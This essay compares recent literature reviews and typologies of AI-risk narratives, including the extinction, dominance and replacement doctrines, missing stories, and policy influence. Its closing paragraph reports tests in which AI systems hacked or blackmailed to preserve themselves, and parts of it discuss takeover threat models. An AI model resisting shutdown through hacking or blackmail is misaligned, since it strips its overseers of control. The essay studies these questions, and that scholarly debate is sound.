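Two 2026 literature reviews in the journal *AI and Ethics* happen to cover 81 texts each, but they give very different impressions of the field.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers to find out which assumptions make an out-of-control AI seem plausible. In September 2024, they searched two large academic databases for papers that mention AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mention "rogue AI". They found 233 results, removed duplicates and papers that barely discussed the subject, and read the remaining 81.

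Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, for instance through its scores in games and tests. Many also link the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Estimates of probabilities and dates are common. Almost no paper discusses the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that such an AI would depend on. In one exception, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow any intelligence explosion. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are too speculative for policymakers to prioritize.

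The review reports most of these findings with words like "many" and "few" instead of counts, so readers cannot tell whether a pattern appears in 30 papers or 60. Its criticism that material conditions are missing may well be fair to the papers it covers, but it does not fit AI 2027 or the Centre for Future Generations' Arms Race, which came out a few months later and depend heavily on chips and politics. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, although it mentions an earlier finding that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate.

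*AI Risk: Structuring the Debate* (2026) draws on a broader search. It includes texts that discuss, at least minimally, what "risk" means in connection with AI, and excludes those that only list dangers. The sample consists of 60 journal articles, 18 conference papers, two book chapters and a preprint. Only eight of the 81 titles mention existential, catastrophic or extreme risks or artificial general intelligence, while twelve name the EU's AI Act or its draft.

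Judging by titles, existential risk is the topic of every paper in one sample and about a tenth of those in the other. Titles are a crude guide, since a paper on company audits may also discuss extinction. The proportions differ because the searches used different terms, and a search for "human extinction" returns papers on that subject. Neither proportion therefore measures the narrative's share of the whole literature.

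### Three doctrines and what the sorting adds

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts experts' public statements into three positions. In the dominance doctrine, the first country or company to build superintelligence gains enough military and economic advantage to disarm everyone else easily. In the extinction doctrine, nobody can control the superintelligence, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks, but countries and economies continue to work much as they do now.

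People who doubt that superintelligence will soon transform the world fall under the replacement doctrine. Those who expect it soon fall under dominance if they think its makers will control it, and under extinction if they don't. Dominance and extinction share most of their premises, including that AI will soon speed up its own development. Amadori and colleagues admit that the boundaries are not strict and that many experts hedge between doctrines. They are not neutral in this debate, since they work at the AI company Conjecture and at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence.

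Their categories only partly match those of Oldenburg and Papyshev:

| View | Oldenburg and Papyshev | Amadori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | Existential risk | Extinction |
| The first to build superintelligence rules everyone else | No separate group | Dominance |
| AI brings growth and abundance | Acceleration | No separate doctrine |
| AI already harms vulnerable people | Present harms | No separate doctrine |
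| AI takes over much work in a world that stays recognisable | No separate group | Replacement |

Only loss of control has its own category in both schemes, and it is also the whole subject of the review by Bareis and colleagues. The other categories depend on the question each team used for sorting. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked which risks each group worries about, so present harms became a category. Amadori and colleagues asked how powerful AI will become and who will control it. Under their scheme, a critic of police surveillance and an economist who looks forward to cheap services could both fall under the replacement doctrine, because neither expects superintelligence to overturn the world order.

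Studies can even place the same person on opposite sides. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose Andreessen to represent opponents of the existential risk narrative, while Bareis and colleagues name him among the people whose political connections helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking.

Broad categories also tend to look more dominant than narrow ones. The extinction doctrine covers both a sudden takeover by one machine and a gradual transfer of power to many, which Clarke and Martin treated as different stories. The 2020 expert survey shows the effect, because a reviewer would find a clear leading narrative only by combining three of its five routes.

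### Stories that experts missed

Counting existing texts cannot identify stories that nobody tells. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling asked 25 academics which stories about AI were common and which were absent. They interviewed the academics online in the summer of 2020. The participants worked in fields from computing and engineering to literature and education, and sixteen did not identify as male.

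The interviewees thought that the common stories were polarised, with AI either solving every problem or destroying jobs, privacy or humanity. They mentioned superintelligence, humanoid robots, surveillance and the power of large technology companies. Several believed that superintelligence distracts from more pressing problems.

Interviewees noted a lack of stories about AI in art, science, education, healthcare and community life, about its part in fighting climate change or injustice, and, above all, about its ordinary uses. One pointed out that AI does much of its useful work in factories, farms and postal centres, where storytellers rarely go. Another said, "A lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories." The improvements are often small, which makes for a weak plot.

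Chubb and colleagues also blame the storytellers' incentives and backgrounds. Sensational stories attract attention and advertising revenue, technology companies want to sell products, and the best-known voices come from a narrow social group, mostly privileged white men. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. Chubb and colleagues say they recorded experts' beliefs about narratives and did not examine the narratives themselves. They also asked the experts specifically for missing stories, which encourages people to name some.

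Some of these stories do exist in the research literature. Barnett and colleagues' sample includes research on chatbots for migrant workers' healthcare, older people's use of voice assistants for health information, and journalists' tools for detecting fake videos. Most of the AI papers in that sample appeared after the interviews, so the interviewees may have been right at the time. Such stories may also stay in conference proceedings and never reach the public.

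For risk scenarios, the environment is the most important item on the interviewees' list. Their impression that it gets little attention is consistent with the scenario sets of the British government and the Centre for Future Generations.

Later studies include a little more about who tells these stories. According to Bareis and colleagues, the existential risk papers mostly present the views of computer scientists and engineers, and prominently cite philosophers such as Bostrom. Neither they nor Barnett and colleagues report which countries the papers' authors come from. Barnett and colleagues reviewed only work in English, although a few of the papers involve communities far from Silicon Valley, such as the ovaHimba in Namibia and Angola.

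Some evidence by country exists for governments. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of policy papers from China, France, Germany and the United States. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but their political and economic plans differed. The claim that a narrow group writes most AI stories therefore rests largely on impressions, at least regarding nationality.

### Texts, origins and influence

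These studies show that loss of control is a recurring theme with its own literature, but none establishes that one narrative appears in most texts. A larger collection would not settle the matter by itself. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. Its entries are risks rather than storylines, and some may be frequent because taxonomy writers copy them from each other. An earlier version of the repository is also one of the 81 texts in *AI Risk*, so combining the two collections could count the same work twice.

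A better starting point would be a complete set of texts written for the same purpose. Oldenburg and Papyshev mention a study of one such set, 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act, in which stakeholder groups framed their concerns differently. A researcher could classify all 302 and report the proportion in each category, though the results would apply only to people who respond to European consultations.

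The reviewers did not count independent origins. They would have had to trace each storyline through citations, acknowledgements and shared details to texts with no visible source, and they would still have missed some borrowing. The evidence suggests that there are considerably fewer origins than texts. Bareis and colleagues found several papers that rely on the same expert survey for the arrival of human-level AI, and many that refer to Bostrom. Recent scenario projects also share advisers and data. These links show that authors depend on each other, but not that the takeover narrative has fewer independent origins than its rivals, because nobody has traced the stories about surveillance or economic abundance in the same way.

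The evidence is most direct for the influence of dominant narratives on decisions. Bareis and colleagues report that in 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. The Center, an American organisation, also helped draft a Californian bill on safety tests and developers' liability. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent advocate of AI safety, was appointed to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

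These examples show that the narrative has reached people in power, but not that it changed what they did. The governor of California rejected the bill. Bengio is also one of the world's best-known computer scientists, so the Commission had other reasons to choose him. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, critical scholarship on present harms helped to shape the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. Judged by laws in force, the present-harms narrative may have had more success in Europe than the extinction narrative.

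The evidence therefore supports calling the extinction narrative dominant only in a weak sense of influence, which is that it receives attention in politics. To show stronger influence, a researcher would need to compare successive drafts of a law or ask officials which accounts they used, and then consider what the officials would have decided without those accounts.

### Imitation or a shared argument

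Bareis and colleagues attribute the takeover narrative's success partly to its drama and partly to companies that profit from hype. But many authors may tell similar stories because they find the same argument convincing. Someone who hasn't read Bostrom could still work out that a very capable AI with unintended goals would have a reason and the means to stop people from interfering. Medical textbooks similarly agree that smoking causes cancer because the evidence supports it.

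The doctrines lend this reply some support. People who expect one country to dominate the world through superintelligence want something very different from people who fear extinction. Yet, as Amadori and colleagues point out, both groups accept that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be impossible to control, and they disagree about whether engineers will solve the problem in time. An argument that convinces rivals probably has some merit, although the rivals may have drawn on the same sources.

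Details can help distinguish imitation from independent reasoning. People who copy a story tend to keep its accidental features, as Shell's planners kept the date of 1975, while people who reason separately should agree on the main steps and differ on the rest. Takeover stories show both patterns. They vary widely in speed, in the number of systems and in what goes wrong, but Clymer's story of 2025 follows Bostrom's phases in their original order.

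To judge whether an argument is sound, readers need evidence about its steps, not its origin. Thorstad's objections to rapid self-improvement are useful because they provide such evidence.

Some evidence now makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation. Amadori and colleagues cite researchers at Anthropic and Palisade Research who found that AI systems hacked or blackmailed to preserve themselves in tests, though the systems were not capable enough to succeed outside them. METR's 2026 study of agents inside four AI companies adds to this evidence. But imitation is difficult to rule out in such experiments, because language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.
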